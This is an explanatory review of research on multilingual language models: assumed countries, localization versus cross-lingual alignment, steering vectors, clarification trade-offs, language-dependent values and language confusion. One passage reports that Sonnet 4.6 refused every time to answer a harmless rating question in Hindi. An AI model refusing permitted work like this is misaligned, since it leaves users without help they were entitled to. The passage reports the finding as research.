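A model can't tell from a question in Spanish which of the 20 Spanish-speaking countries the user lives in, and the user may not live in any of them. Migrants, foreign students and their families often ask about local rules in the language they find easiest. Someone in Berlin, for example, may well ask about German unemployment insurance in Chinese.

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested what happens to such questions. They wrote 60 short prompts about law and public services, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and Chinese and without naming a country. They gave them to four American and three Chinese models under three conditions: with no instruction, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator then labelled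 which country's rules each of the 2,520 replies mainly relied on. This table gives the percentages for the first and last conditions:

| Models and language | US rules, no instruction | Chinese rules, no instruction | US rules, one answer only | Chinese rules, one answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American models, English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 69.6 | 0.8 |
| American models, Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 58.8 |
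| Chinese models, English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 81.1 | 0.6 |
| Chinese models, Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 5.6 | 46.1 |

Most of the other replies compared several countries or spoke in general terms. The language of the prompt mattered far more than where the developer was based, and all seven models showed the same pattern. When told to give one answer, the models relied on US rules in 74.5% of English replies and on Chinese rules in 53.3% of Chinese ones. Telling them to be concise had no such effect, so a company can ask for short answers without making its assistant assume a country.

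Wang and Suresh found that Chinese prompts almost never brought out American rules. This seems to conflict with LocQA, but they labelled the main country in a reply, while LocQA counts any US answer that a reply offers. LocQA also averages over 11 languages, and training data probably contains more about Chinese institutions in Chinese than about, for example, Haitian institutions in French.

The prompts are bare phrases, and a real user would usually give more detail. A second annotator agreed with the first on 83% of a sample of 150 replies. The companies that run the models may add hidden instructions about location, so the results describe the replies users get but can't show that training caused them.

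### Naming the country

Users can avoid the problem by saying where they live. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", the usual colour there. Japanese people learning English often do the reverse and say "green" in English.

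The researchers call this difference the *explicit–implicit localization gap*. They measured it with questions that offered one American option and one from Bangladesh, France, Russia or Turkey. Some asked which of two names or cities was more likely to be the user's, and others were about things like food and traditions. They defined the gap as:

gap = accuracy in English after "I live in [country]" − accuracy in the local language with no country

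The gap was above 10 percentage points for most of the seven models and reached 68 points for Aya 8B in Bengali. It was smaller for larger models, falling from 35 points for Gemma 2 9B to 22 for Gemma 2 27B. When only the language indicated the country, Gemma 2 9B chose the local option for 55% to 62% of questions, depending on the country, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the prompt named the country, the model chose the local option for 86% to 91%.

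This definition changes both the language and the mention of a country, so some of the gap may arise because models are better at English. Some of the questions also have no right answer until the user says where they live. Without that information, GPT-4o sensibly declined to answer 64% of the questions about the user's city. Even for the United States, models did better when an English prompt said that the user lived there, so they evidently don't infer from English alone that someone is American.

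A single local word such as *baguette* or *rickshaw* in front of the question was enough of a hint to shrink the gap dramatically in every model. But a hint doesn't always have the same effect as a plain statement. In an example from *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026), a user called Lucas mentions samba and asks about the quantity of eggs in a picture, and Gemini 3.1 answers "half". If the user says "I am from Brazil", it answers "some".

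Naming the country can make open-ended writing less varied. Veselovsky and colleagues had models respond thirty times to each of 24 prompts, such as a request for a story about a boy and his kite, and measured how similar the responses were. Identical texts would score 1. For Gemma 2 9B, naming the country raised the average score from 0.337 to 0.368, and the other open models showed similar rises. The rise for GPT-4o, from 0.317 to 0.324, was within the margin of error.

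GPT-4o also judged responses in pairs. In all five languages, it rated Gemma's responses as both more stereotypical and more faithful to the culture when the prompt named the country. Both results would follow if naming the country simply added more details specific to it. A kite story that could happen anywhere has few details that a judge could consider either stereotypical or Turkish.

The researchers then tried to get the benefit without changing the prompt. They recorded the model's internal activity with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", and averaged the difference to get a *steering vector*. They added this vector to one of the model's layers as it answered. In Gemma 2 9B, this recovered between a quarter and two thirds of the gain from naming the country. Responses were almost as varied as with the plain prompt and, except in French, less stereotypical than with the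 country named. *YaPO* (2026) learns the vector by training instead of averaging, and reports a better balance between prompts that name the country and prompts that don't.

With steering, somebody still has to work out where the user is and choose the Turkish vector. Veselovsky and colleagues also tested a "universal" vector, averaged over other cultures, which pushes a model towards whichever culture goes with the prompt's language. It helped somewhat, but it would make the answer given to the Chinese speaker in Berlin even more culturally Chinese.

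### The price of making languages agree

Developers often work in the opposite direction. They want *cross-lingual transfer*, in which a model uses in one language what it learned in another. To get it, they use *cross-lingual alignment*, which makes the model's internal activity more similar for sentences with the same meaning. This should help with the question about water. Han and colleagues measured how it affects answers to questions like the one about the emergency number.

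They plotted the results on a *transfer–localization plane*. One axis is the change in accuracy on universal questions from Global-MMLU, and the other is the change on local questions from *BLEnD* with country names removed. Each change is relative to the same model before alignment, so a method that improved both would land in the upper right.

They tried four methods on Gemma 3 12B:

- **Multilingual instruction tuning** trains the model on about 6,000 English requests and replies, machine-translated into six languages.
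- **Middle-layer alignment** adds a training goal that pulls together the activity for a sentence and its translation in one of the middle layers.
- **Cross-lingual optimization** trains the model to prefer a reply in the language of the request over the same reply in another language.
- **English steering** involves no training and adds a vector that pushes the model's activity towards its pattern for English.

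These are the average accuracies over Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic, with the change in points:

| Method | Universal questions | Local questions |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 58.9% | 47.6% |
| English steering | 59.1% (+0.3) | 47.0% (−0.6) |
| Multilingual instruction tuning | 59.7% (+0.9) | 46.9% (−0.7) |
| Cross-lingual optimization | 60.8% (+1.9) | 44.3% (−3.4) |
| Middle-layer alignment | 61.2% (+2.3) | 45.0% (−2.7) |

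Every method improved performance on universal questions and reduced it on local ones. The two methods with the largest gains also had the largest losses, and for both the loss was larger than the gain.

The model had retained some of this local knowledge. Han and colleagues built a second steering vector from the difference between questions that did and didn't name a country, much as Veselovsky and colleagues had. English steering worked best at layer 20 of the model's 48, and local steering at layer 28. Using both raised the original model's score from 47.6% to 55.4% on local questions, and from 58.9% to 59.4% on universal ones. Nearly all of the local gain came from the vector at layer 28, which raised the score to 55.3% on its own.

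Steering reduced the trade-off but didn't remove it. After cross-lingual optimization, the model steered with the two vectors scored 61.0% on universal questions and 50.9% on local ones. Both scores are higher than the unsteered original model's, but the local score is 4.5 points lower than the original model's with the same steering.

These results come from one 12-billion-parameter model, so nobody knows yet whether larger models face the same trade-off or whether the same layers matter in them. The local vector also came from 100 *BLEnD* questions, so some of its benefit may be specific to that test.

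A more basic problem is that the researchers treated each language as if it belonged to one country. After removing the country from each question, they accepted only Spain's answers in Spanish and only Algeria's in Arabic. A model that gave a correct Mexican or Egyptian answer lost marks, so the local axis partly measures whether the model guessed the country the researchers had in mind.

The gains may also be narrow. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that training a model to be consistent across languages helped little on new tasks unless their answers were formatted like those in training. It also warns that pushing too hard for consistency could make answers in other languages more like the typical English one.

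### Equal quality and identical advice

Many requests have no single correct answer, local or universal. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra wrote 20 requests for advice, based on real chatbot conversations, on topics such as sleeping better, investing savings and preparing for a job interview. They put each request to five small or medium-sized models in English, Hindi, Chinese, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew, ten times per language. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 5 for qualities such as completeness, accuracy and practicality.

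All five models did best in English, and their replies were consistently worse in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, Chinese and Portuguese. The judge might have preferred English text, so the researchers translated some replies in both directions. English replies translated into Hindi still scored higher than Hindi replies translated into English.

They then translated the other replies into English and had the judge assign each one to a culture. It usually chose the culture associated with the original language. In a separate test of cultural facts, Qwen3-14B's accuracy also varied with the language of the question, and by much more than when the researchers added random characters to the prompt.

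The evidence about quality is stronger than the evidence about culture. The judge had to choose from six cultures, even when a reply showed none. At least one request also wasn't neutral. It gives the price of a house in lakhs, an Indian unit of 100,000, so even the English version points to India. The paper also claims that the change in cultural context affects the quality of the advice, but it measured the two separately and can't show that one caused the other.

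Jain and Chopra say people should get advice of similar quality in whatever language they ask. That seems right, but the content doesn't have to be identical. One of their requests is for a week of meals without meat, with 3,000 calories and 120 grams of protein a day. A good plan for someone in Delhi might rely on lentils and paneer, and a good plan for someone in São Paulo on black beans. Both plans have to meet the calorie and protein targets. A Hindi plan that falls 40 grams short on protein is worse than a correct English one, but an exact translation of the English plan could also be worse if its ingredients are hard to find in Delhi. The judge could not have checked this, because it had no information about where the user lived.

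The same distinction resolves part of the dispute between consistency and adaptation. Resck and colleagues defend consistency, but only in the answers a particular person gets. They note that a model could be perfectly consistent and still ignore the user, for example by giving a Mexican user the American answer in every language. Supporters of adaptation can agree, since what people need depends on where they live and who they are. A bilingual person in Guadalajara should be told about Mexican tax law whether they ask in Spanish or English.

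The main disagreement is about how a model should answer when its only information about the user is their language. In the survey by Bui and colleagues, American medical professionals leaned slightly towards adapting the answer, but German and Spanish professionals did not. For medical advice, finding out which country the patient is in could often make the choice unnecessary.

### Guess, list or ask

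A model that doesn't know the user's country can guess, give several answers or ask. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, treat the choice as a calculation:

reward = accuracy − α × (number of questions asked) − β × (number of words in the answer)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, α is the penalty for asking the user a question, and β is the penalty for each word. Asking is worthwhile if it would raise expected accuracy by more than α points. Giving a list that adds *m* words is worthwhile if it would raise expected accuracy by more than β × *m* points.

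Suppose someone asks for the emergency number in Spanish, and the model estimates a 60% chance that the right answer is 911 and a 40% chance that it is 112. Guessing 911 has an expected score of 60 out of 100. Listing both numbers with their countries raises that to 100 but adds about ten words, so with a one-point penalty per word it scores 90. Asking which country the person is in scores 80 if the penalty for a question is 20 points, but the penalty should be far higher here because the person may need help immediately. Asking is better for a question about income tax, because a list covering 20 countries would run to hundreds of words and the user can usually take a moment to name one. The share of the body that is water is the same in every country, so the model should just answer.

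Berant and colleagues told Gemma 2 9B in the prompt how heavily questions and words would be penalized, then had it answer ambiguous questions from a simulated user. Before training, it failed to adapt to the penalties, even when it reasoned about them first. They then trained it on the conversations that earned the highest rewards. It learned to ask clarifying questions when the penalty for questions was low and to list possible answers when the penalty for words was low, and its accuracy improved. It also adapted to penalties it hadn't seen in training.

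Their work used questions about trivia and financial documents, not countries, and treated every interpretation as equally likely. For a question in Spanish, that would give Honduras the same weight as Mexico. Someone also has to set the costs, which vary from user to user.

Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask for the location when the rules differ between countries and the user hasn't given one, or, if it answers first, that it begin by stating which country's rules it is using. They add that frequent questions can burden users, especially newcomers who don't yet know the local terms. Neither study tested its proposals on real users.

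LocQA's global bias score doesn't reflect good behaviour of this kind. A model that always asked which country the user meant would score about −0.26, because it would never give the US answer. One that always gave a clearly labelled list of countries, including the United States, would score about 0.74, far above even Grok 4.

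## Do a model's values shift with language as bilingual people's do?

Models judge questions of value, such as whether divorce is justifiable, differently in different languages. These differences aren't necessarily faults, because bilingual people's judgments can also change with the language they are using. A person's location determines which emergency number to give them, but it doesn't settle such questions, because people in the same country disagree about them.

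Whether a model's judgments vary with language is a separate question from whether they vary as the judgments of populations do, and from whether a model should take on a population's values at all. Most of the evidence concerns the first question, where an effect is easiest to show.

### What changes when bilingual people change language

Psychologists call it *cultural frame switching* when people who know two cultures interpret things through whichever one their surroundings bring to mind. In the best-known experiment, published in 2000, Ying-yi Hong and colleagues used pictures rather than languages. They showed students in Hong Kong either American symbols, such as the flag, or Chinese ones, such as a dragon. The students then explained why one fish in a drawing was swimming ahead of a group. Those who had seen Chinese symbols gave more weight to outside causes, such as the other fish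 chasing it.

Later experiments varied the language people used. In 2002 Michael Ross, Elaine Xun and Anne Wilson asked Chinese-born students in Canada to describe themselves in either Chinese or English. Those who wrote in Chinese more often mentioned the groups they belonged to and agreed more with Chinese cultural views. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* cites a similar finding, that Chinese-English bilinguals were more positive about mental health issues when they read the same scenario in English. Survey researchers call this the language-of-interview effect, and *Implicit bias in digital health* compares it to the effect of prompting a model in different languages.

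Not all bilingual people's responses shift with language. In 2004 Li-Jun Ji and colleagues asked Chinese bilinguals which two of three things belonged together, such as a monkey, a panda and a banana. People from mainland China and Taiwan paired things by relationship (the monkey eats the banana) more often in Chinese than in English. Language made no difference for people from Hong Kong and Singapore, who had learned English earlier. Verónica Benet-Martínez and colleagues found that when Chinese Americans who felt their two cultures were in conflict saw symbols of one culture, their responses shifted toward the other.

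A 2008 meta-analysis by Daphna Oyserman and Spike Lee pooled experiments that used language or other means to prompt people to think in individualist or collectivist terms. The average effects were moderate for styles of thinking but small for values. These estimates may be too high, since several famous effects of this general kind later failed to replicate.

The *foreign-language effect* is a different phenomenon, in which people decide differently in a foreign language than in their native one. In 2014 Albert Costa and colleagues asked native speakers of Spanish and English whether they would push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people. About 18% said yes in their native language and 44% in the foreign one. When they only had to pull a switch to divert the trolley, about 80% said yes in either language. A 2021 meta-analysis by Circi and colleagues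 confirmed that the effect holds on average. The usual explanation is that a foreign language stirs less emotion.

Frame switching should bring a person's answers closer to those of the language's native speakers, while the foreign-language effect should push answers in the same direction whichever language is foreign. The second kind of shift therefore wouldn't reflect the culture associated with either language. A language model has no native language, but it is trained on far less text in some languages than in others. Its answers could therefore change either because it has learned what speakers of a language tend to say or because it handles that language less well.

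### Chinese and English prompts

The best-known evidence for something like frame switching in models comes from "Cultural tendencies in generative AI" (Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Doris Zhang, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). Lu, Song and Zhang gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 standard psychological tests, running each test 100 times in Chinese and 100 times in English (Dolan, 2026, *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*).

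In one test, the models chose between pairs of circles to represent a person's relationship with relatives or colleagues. In Chinese, they chose pairs with more overlap. They also attributed behaviour more to circumstances and less to personality in Chinese, and gave higher odds that two fighting kindergarteners would one day become lovers. The researchers described the effects as medium to large.

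GPT's practical advice also changed with the language. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, it tended to recommend an insurance slogan about "your family's future" in Chinese and one about "your peace of mind" in English. When the researchers asked it in English to answer as a Chinese person, its answers became more like those it gave in Chinese.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute this. They tested eight newer models, four American and four Chinese, on 30 to 60 items per experiment, compared with 4 to 12 per task in the original study. In one experiment, the models rated how likely a situation was to improve, from 0 to 1. Changing the language moved the average rating by 0.005, while adding a sentence about how people often grow and change moved it by 0.165.

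Psychologists measure such differences with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Here *d* was 0.045 for language and about 2.1 for the added sentence. The comparison is less damning than it looks, because the added sentence did more than reword the prompt. It told the model that people change, which is evidence about whether a quarrel will end.

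Sun and Wang's instructions could also have removed the effect. In their sample prompt, they told models not to assume anything unstated, including cultural background, and to give a neutral rating if the scenario lacked detail. In the experiment on the causes of behaviour, models had to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages, although Lu and colleagues had already found that a similar instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones. Alibaba's Qwen's answers still shifted noticeably with language in that experiment (*d* = 0.54). The replication is good evidence that the effect depends on the model and the prompt, but it only weakly suggests that GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 never had it.

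Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, tested GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, together with an image generator from each company, on eight tasks. They ran each model 100 times per task and language. These are some of the averages over both companies' models:

| Measure | In Chinese | In English | *d* | Compared with differences between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
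| Objects in a generated landscape | 10.71 | 8.91 | 0.49 | Same direction |
| Objects mentioned when describing a picture | 10.06 | 10.90 | 0.36 | Reversed |
| Blaming a colleague's lateness on collective causes | 3.05 | 2.93 | 0.34 | Same direction |
| Pairing things by relationship | 7.10 | 7.04 | 0.03 | No reliable difference |
| Ideal frequency of excited, high-energy feelings | 4.12 | 4.52 | 0.93 | Same direction |
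| Ideal frequency of calm, low-energy feelings | 4.72 | 4.93 | 0.92 | Reversed |

East Asians usually value calm feelings more than Americans do, and Americans value excitement more. But the models rated both higher in English. When prompted in English, ERNIE gave calm feelings the maximum score in all 100 runs, which looks more like the constant cheerfulness of a trained assistant than the outlook of any population. Hu and colleagues conclude that models have a "machine culture" of their own, which neither the developer's country nor the language of the prompt explains.

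Some of the reversals that Hu and colleagues report have more ordinary explanations. A longer description of a picture will usually mention more objects, so the object count should be adjusted for length. The pairing result also averages two opposite shifts. ERNIE paired things by relationship less often in Chinese than in English (5.30 against 6.78), which Hu and colleagues present as a striking reversal. But the published averages imply that GPT-4o moved in the expected direction, from about 7.3 in English to about 8.9 in Chinese. Reversal alone also doesn't distinguish machines from people, since Benet-Martínez found reversals in people too.

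The large values of *d* are also misleading. For calm feelings, *d* is 0.92, but the averages differ by only a fifth of a point. The spread of answers in a human study reflects differences between people, but here it mostly reflects differences between repeated runs of the same prompt. Those differences may be tiny, so a trivial shift can count as "large".

### This plate and that plate

People can also differ in how they use ordinary words. Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026), in *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, asked 320 native speakers of English and Chinese about "this" and "that" (*zhè* and *nà*). In one puzzle, two people stand at opposite ends of a long table with three plates of fruit, one near each person and one in the middle. One person says "Eat this plate of fruit" or "Eat that plate of fruit", someone does, and the participant works out which fruit is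 left.

The next table shows how often people and two of the five models answered as if "this" meant the plate near the speaker and "that" meant the one at the far end. The human figures come from the 40 speakers of each language who saw versions without words like "my" and "your".

| Instruction | People, English | People, Chinese | GPT-5.1, English | GPT-5.1, Chinese | Claude Sonnet 4.5, English | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Chinese |
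|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You say "this" | 76.5% | 84.5% | 72% | 80% | 48% | 0% |
| You say "that" | 81.5% | 52.0% | 30% | 24% | 34% | 6% |
| The other person says "this" | 62.5% | 86.0% | 60% | 70% | 48% | 0% |
| The other person says "that" | 64.0% | 53.0% | 30% | 48% | 24% | 0% |

English speakers distinguished the two words well when they imagined speaking, but about a third kept to their own viewpoint when the other person spoke. Chinese speakers took the other person's viewpoint easily but split almost evenly over what *nà* referred to. Wang and colleagues suggest that Chinese speakers rely more on shared context.

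They also conclude that the models show no cultural differences and reason in an English-centred way, but their figures don't quite support this. Claude's answers differed greatly between the languages, though not in the way people's did. In Chinese, it mostly named a single plate or chose "all of the above". GPT-5.1's answers shifted in the same direction as people's in three of the four rows, though usually by less. With only five scenes, this is at most a hint.

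The main difficulty is that the models were bad at the puzzle. The answer "all of the above" would mean all three plates were still full after someone had emptied one. People almost never chose it, but Qwen3 Max did in 54% to 84% of its replies, depending on the language and instruction. If a model can't solve the puzzle in either language, its answers are weak evidence of whether it has learned how Chinese speakers use *nà*.

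### When a paraphrase looks like a culture

In "Randomness, Not Representation" (2025), Khan and colleagues raised the more general objection that survey-style tests of models' values are unstable, since presenting a question differently without changing its meaning can change the answers as much as a cultural cue does. Hu and colleagues cite the paper for the claim that models' answers vary more with formatting than people's answers vary between cultures.

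Translating a question also rewords it, so with only one wording per language, nobody can tell whether the language or the wording changed the answer. Running each prompt 100 times doesn't help, because every run repeats the same wording.

Even a very small sensitivity to wording could produce a difference as large as the one between Chinese and English in the table above, which was 0.12 points. Suppose that paraphrasing the story about the late colleague changes a model's average rating with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. Two paraphrases would then typically differ by √2 × 0.1, or about 0.14 points.

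The remedy is to write several paraphrases in each language. If there are *k* of them, and each shifts the average by a standard deviation of *s*, then chance differences between the two languages' averages have a standard deviation of

*s* × √(2/*k*)

With ten paraphrases in each language, the standard error of the difference is 0.1 × √(2/10), or about 0.045, so a difference of 0.12 would show a real shift with language. A stricter test is whether answers vary more between languages than among paraphrases within one language. A real shift can fail this test. If it does, the user's wording matters more than the language, and it would be odd to speak of the model's Chinese and English values.

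*Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) tests different prompts in one language as well as prompts in different languages. The largest study of moral dilemmas, *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025), includes a partial check. The researchers wrote 460 scenarios in which a self-driving car must choose whom to save, and translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate. The scenarios vary the victims' species, number, sex, age, fitness and social status. The researchers compared the choices of 19 models with about 40 million human answers from the Moral Machine, an earlier online experiment.

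Every model's preferences varied with language. The standard deviation across languages ranged from 14.7 to 24.7, apparently in percentage points. In Llama 3.1 70B, whose preferences were closest to people's overall, the languages fell into four groups. The model gave more weight to saving animals in one group, which included Georgian, Filipino and Maltese. Another group contained English, Finnish and Chinese. These groups don't match any familiar cultural divisions.

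To check the effect of wording, Jin and colleagues paraphrased the scenarios five ways in 14 languages and tested two Llama models. Two paraphrases of a scenario led to the same choice 81% of the time. Jin and colleagues call this relatively consistent, and it may be, but they don't report how often the models make the same choice when a scenario is given in two languages, such as English and Hindi. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of the variation between languages is due to wording alone.

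Even careful translation can change the meaning of a question. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* had seven models rate humans and AI on several qualities. The largest difference between Chinese and English was for emotional perceptiveness. Translating the terms back into English showed that the Chinese phrase, *shàn jiě rén yì*, is more about being considerate than about sensing emotions, so the models may have rated a different quality in each language.

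### Comparing models with national surveys

If language brings out a population's values, a model's answers in Danish should resemble those of Danes. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with three Gemma models from Google and three OpenAI models. They asked each model to imagine surveying a group of people about a topic, such as abortion, and to write the group's responses. Another model labelled each response as for or against. The researchers then correlated the share in favour with results from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which ask representative samples of adults about their values.

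The highest correlations were around 0.4. Five of the six models were closer to American opinion than to local opinion in Dutch, three in Danish, and none in Portuguese. When the models answered in English, all six were closer to American opinion than to that of English speakers in general. Gemma models that did better on language tests also matched local values better in all four languages. For OpenAI's models this held only in English, and in Dutch the relationship was significantly negative. Three models per company is too few to say much about why.

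The best predictor of agreement with a population was whether a model agreed with itself. Resampled human surveys correlated with one another at 0.66 to 0.84, while the models were less consistent across rewordings of the same topic. This limits how closely any model can appear to match people:

measured correlation ≈ true correlation × √(model's consistency × survey's consistency)

If a model's consistency were 0.4 and the survey's 0.75, even a perfect underlying match would produce a correlation of only about 0.55. A low correlation can therefore mean that the model has the wrong values or that it barely has stable ones, and these two problems would need different remedies.

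Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, covered many more countries but only one model, GPT-4o-mini. They used 13 survey items on how justifiable things such as divorce or cheating on taxes are, rated from 1 to 10. The model answered each item ten times in every language used in the surveys. For countries with several languages, they weighted the answers by each language's share of the country's questionnaires.

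GPT-4o-mini's answers varied by language, but they matched local opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They condemned tax cheating and bribery almost everywhere, and more strongly than people do. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, they varied much less between countries than people's answers did. The paper is inconsistent about whether the model was stricter or more accepting on these issues. One passage describes it as stricter than people outside the West, while another describes its answers as moving towards the more accepting range of Western countries. On political violence, which people reject nearly everywhere, the model's answers varied more than people's.

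Vicario and colleagues interpret the results as moral convergence between Western countries and the rest, but their method guarantees some of that convergence. Argentina, Mexico and Peru get identical scores because the surveys there were entirely in Spanish, and 95% of Spain's score comes from the same Spanish answers. 86% of Kenya's score and 55% of Nigeria's come from the same English answers as Britain's. Comparing only countries that have a language to themselves would be fairer.

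A more direct test uses moral judgments from speakers of each language. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, gave 13 open models dilemmas from a collection called UniMoral, for which speakers of six languages had supplied the judgments separately. They scored the models by F1, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect:

| Language | Agreement with its own speakers (F1) |
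|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The models answered differently in Hindi than in English, but their Hindi answers poorly matched Hindi speakers' views. Disagreement among the annotators may partly explain this, since it makes them harder for any model to match. On a set of dilemmas that Chinese annotators had judged, answers in English also matched the annotators slightly better than answers in Chinese did, although answers in Russian matched best.

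Farid and colleagues also analysed the explanations that one model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave for its judgments. Reasoning about consequences dominated in every language except Hindi, where duty came first. If a model's weak languages worked like a person's foreign languages, the Hindi explanations should have been among the most focused on consequences. Duty features in accounts of South Asian ethics, so the Hindi result could reflect culture, but a single model's explanations can't establish that.

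The values that newer models express still vary with language. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?* (2026), a LessWrong blog post, describes a small test of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The models rated topics from 0 to 100 for how important and positive they are for society, 20 times in each of four languages. In Arabic, scores were generally lower for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher for religion. Scores for democracy and free speech changed little.

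The Arabic results fit what surveys find in many Arab countries. But Chinese prompts produced relatively high scores for homosexuality in GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, although most Chinese respondents to the World Values Survey disapprove of it. Sonnet 4.6 refused to answer all 20 times it was asked in Hindi. No population's values explain those refusals, and the post has no explanation for them either.

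The effect of language differs between current models, even in direction. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested models on personal dilemmas and found that Claude gave more collectivist answers in the user's native language, while Gemini gave more individualist ones. GPT-5.4's answers changed with the country the user named but not with the language. If models had simply absorbed each population's values along with its language, their answers should at least have shifted in the same direction.

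### Should a model adopt local values?

A model that matched every national survey could still give bad answers. Jin and colleagues point out that the human answers in their study show what people prefer, not what a machine should do. For example, participants in the Moral Machine tended to save people of higher social status, but few people would want a self-driving car to follow that rule.

How a model should answer depends on whether the user wants a report of what people think or the model's own judgment. Rystrøm and colleagues asked models to imagine how people would respond, so the right standard for that task is whether the answers match the population's views, such as what Danes think about abortion. The slogan test by Lu and colleagues is similar, but the relevant population is the insurer's customers. A manager who asks in Chinese about selling insurance in Ohio could get bad advice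 from a model that infers customers' tastes from the language of the question.

Judgments and personal advice are harder. Someone who asks in Arabic whether to tell their parents about a same-sex relationship may face consequences that an American would not, and good advice has to take these into account. A model can do that without endorsing the parents' views. If its answers are more disapproving of homosexuality in Arabic, the people most likely to suffer are gay Arabic speakers. The conflict Hershcovich and colleagues describe between respecting a culture and protecting the people its values hurt is especially serious here, because the user may be one of those people and have nobody else to ask.

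The views a model learns from text in a language may differ from those of the language's speakers. Waight (2026) reports that text scripted or curated by the Chinese state appears in models' training data. Training an open model further on such text made its answers about China's leaders and institutions more positive. Commercial models were also more positive about them in Chinese than in English. A developer who treated this difference as cultural adaptation would be mistaking the government's messaging for public opinion.

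Giving everyone the same judgment isn't neutral either, because going by the surveys, the shared answer will often be closest to American or Western European opinion. Vicario and colleagues worry that models could put pressure on local norms when people consult them about ethical questions. That concern is fair, but it supports presenting the disagreement and letting users decide at least as much as it supports repeating the local majority's view.

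In *One Model, Many Personalities*, hilaryan reports that Anthropic found Claude expresses the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and is most likely to challenge assumptions and ask for evidence in English and Russian. Anthropic's researchers suggest uneven training data as a cause and "aren't yet sure how much of this variation is desirable". Some of it may be politeness, because a blunt correction can be ruder in one language than in another. But a Hindi speaker needs to hear about a mistake in their business plan as much as an English speaker does.

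## Does a model reply in the expected language, and can it mix languages as speakers do?

A reply can have suitable facts and values but be in the wrong language, which researchers call *language confusion*. This is easy to recognise when the user has named a language or written in only one, but harder when the user has mixed two, because people who mix languages seldom say which one they expect in reply. If a model mixes languages itself, it also has to choose where to switch and have a reason for switching.

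### Replying in a language the user has named

The standard test is the Language Confusion Benchmark, which Kelly Marchisio and colleagues published in 2024. It covers 15 languages in two settings, as *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) explains. In the monolingual setting, the prompt and the expected reply are in the same language. In the cross-lingual setting, an English prompt asks for a reply in another language. A program then identifies the language of each line of the reply. Some later work, such as *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026), also checks single tokens and whole replies, since a model can switch to English halfway through or insert a single foreign word.

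Strong models now rarely reply in the wrong language. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) report in *Lost in the Tower of Babel* that GPT-4o scored between 96% and 98%. They calculate that ChatGPT, which receives over two billion queries a day, would still reply in the wrong language more than 40 million times a day. That estimate assumes ordinary queries are as hard as the benchmark's, but queries from the many people who write only in English and want replies in English are probably easier.

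Mukherjee and colleagues also tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in 203 languages. The models wrote most short stories and language lessons in the language requested. In longer pieces, they all did almost perfectly in the languages with the most digital text and differed clearly only in those with the least. They seldom refused, so users of poorly supported languages usually got a bad answer instead of a warning. Asking a model which languages it can speak doesn't help much either, since Llama 4 Maverick listed anywhere from 1 to 183, depending on how the researchers worded the question.

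Some models also insert stray characters from another script into their replies. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) found misplaced Latin letters in 0.35% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4, 0.67% from GPT-5-Chat and 5.07% from a large Qwen3 model.

Small models can be much easier to confuse. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) put an irrelevant sentence in Spanish, Hindi or Chinese before each of 500 English trivia questions, with the instruction to ignore it included in the sentence. When the sentence was in Hindi, Llama 3.1 8B used Hindi script in 58% of its answers, while four other small models did so in at most 1.2%.

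This also caused scoring errors, because the program accepted only answers from a fixed list. Llama's measured error rate rose from 42% to 71%. Marwah and colleagues read the replies and found 120 correct ones that the program had marked wrong, such as "Colombia" spelled in Hindi letters. Counting those as correct lowers the error rate to 47%. A test should therefore score the language of a reply separately from its content.

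### Mixed questions in Korean and English

In the studies described so far, the right language for the reply was obvious. *OLA* tests cases where a model has to infer it. The researchers examined 335 conversations in which users mixed Korean and English, taken from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs. Only 45, about 13%, specified the language of the reply, and many of those were requests for translation.

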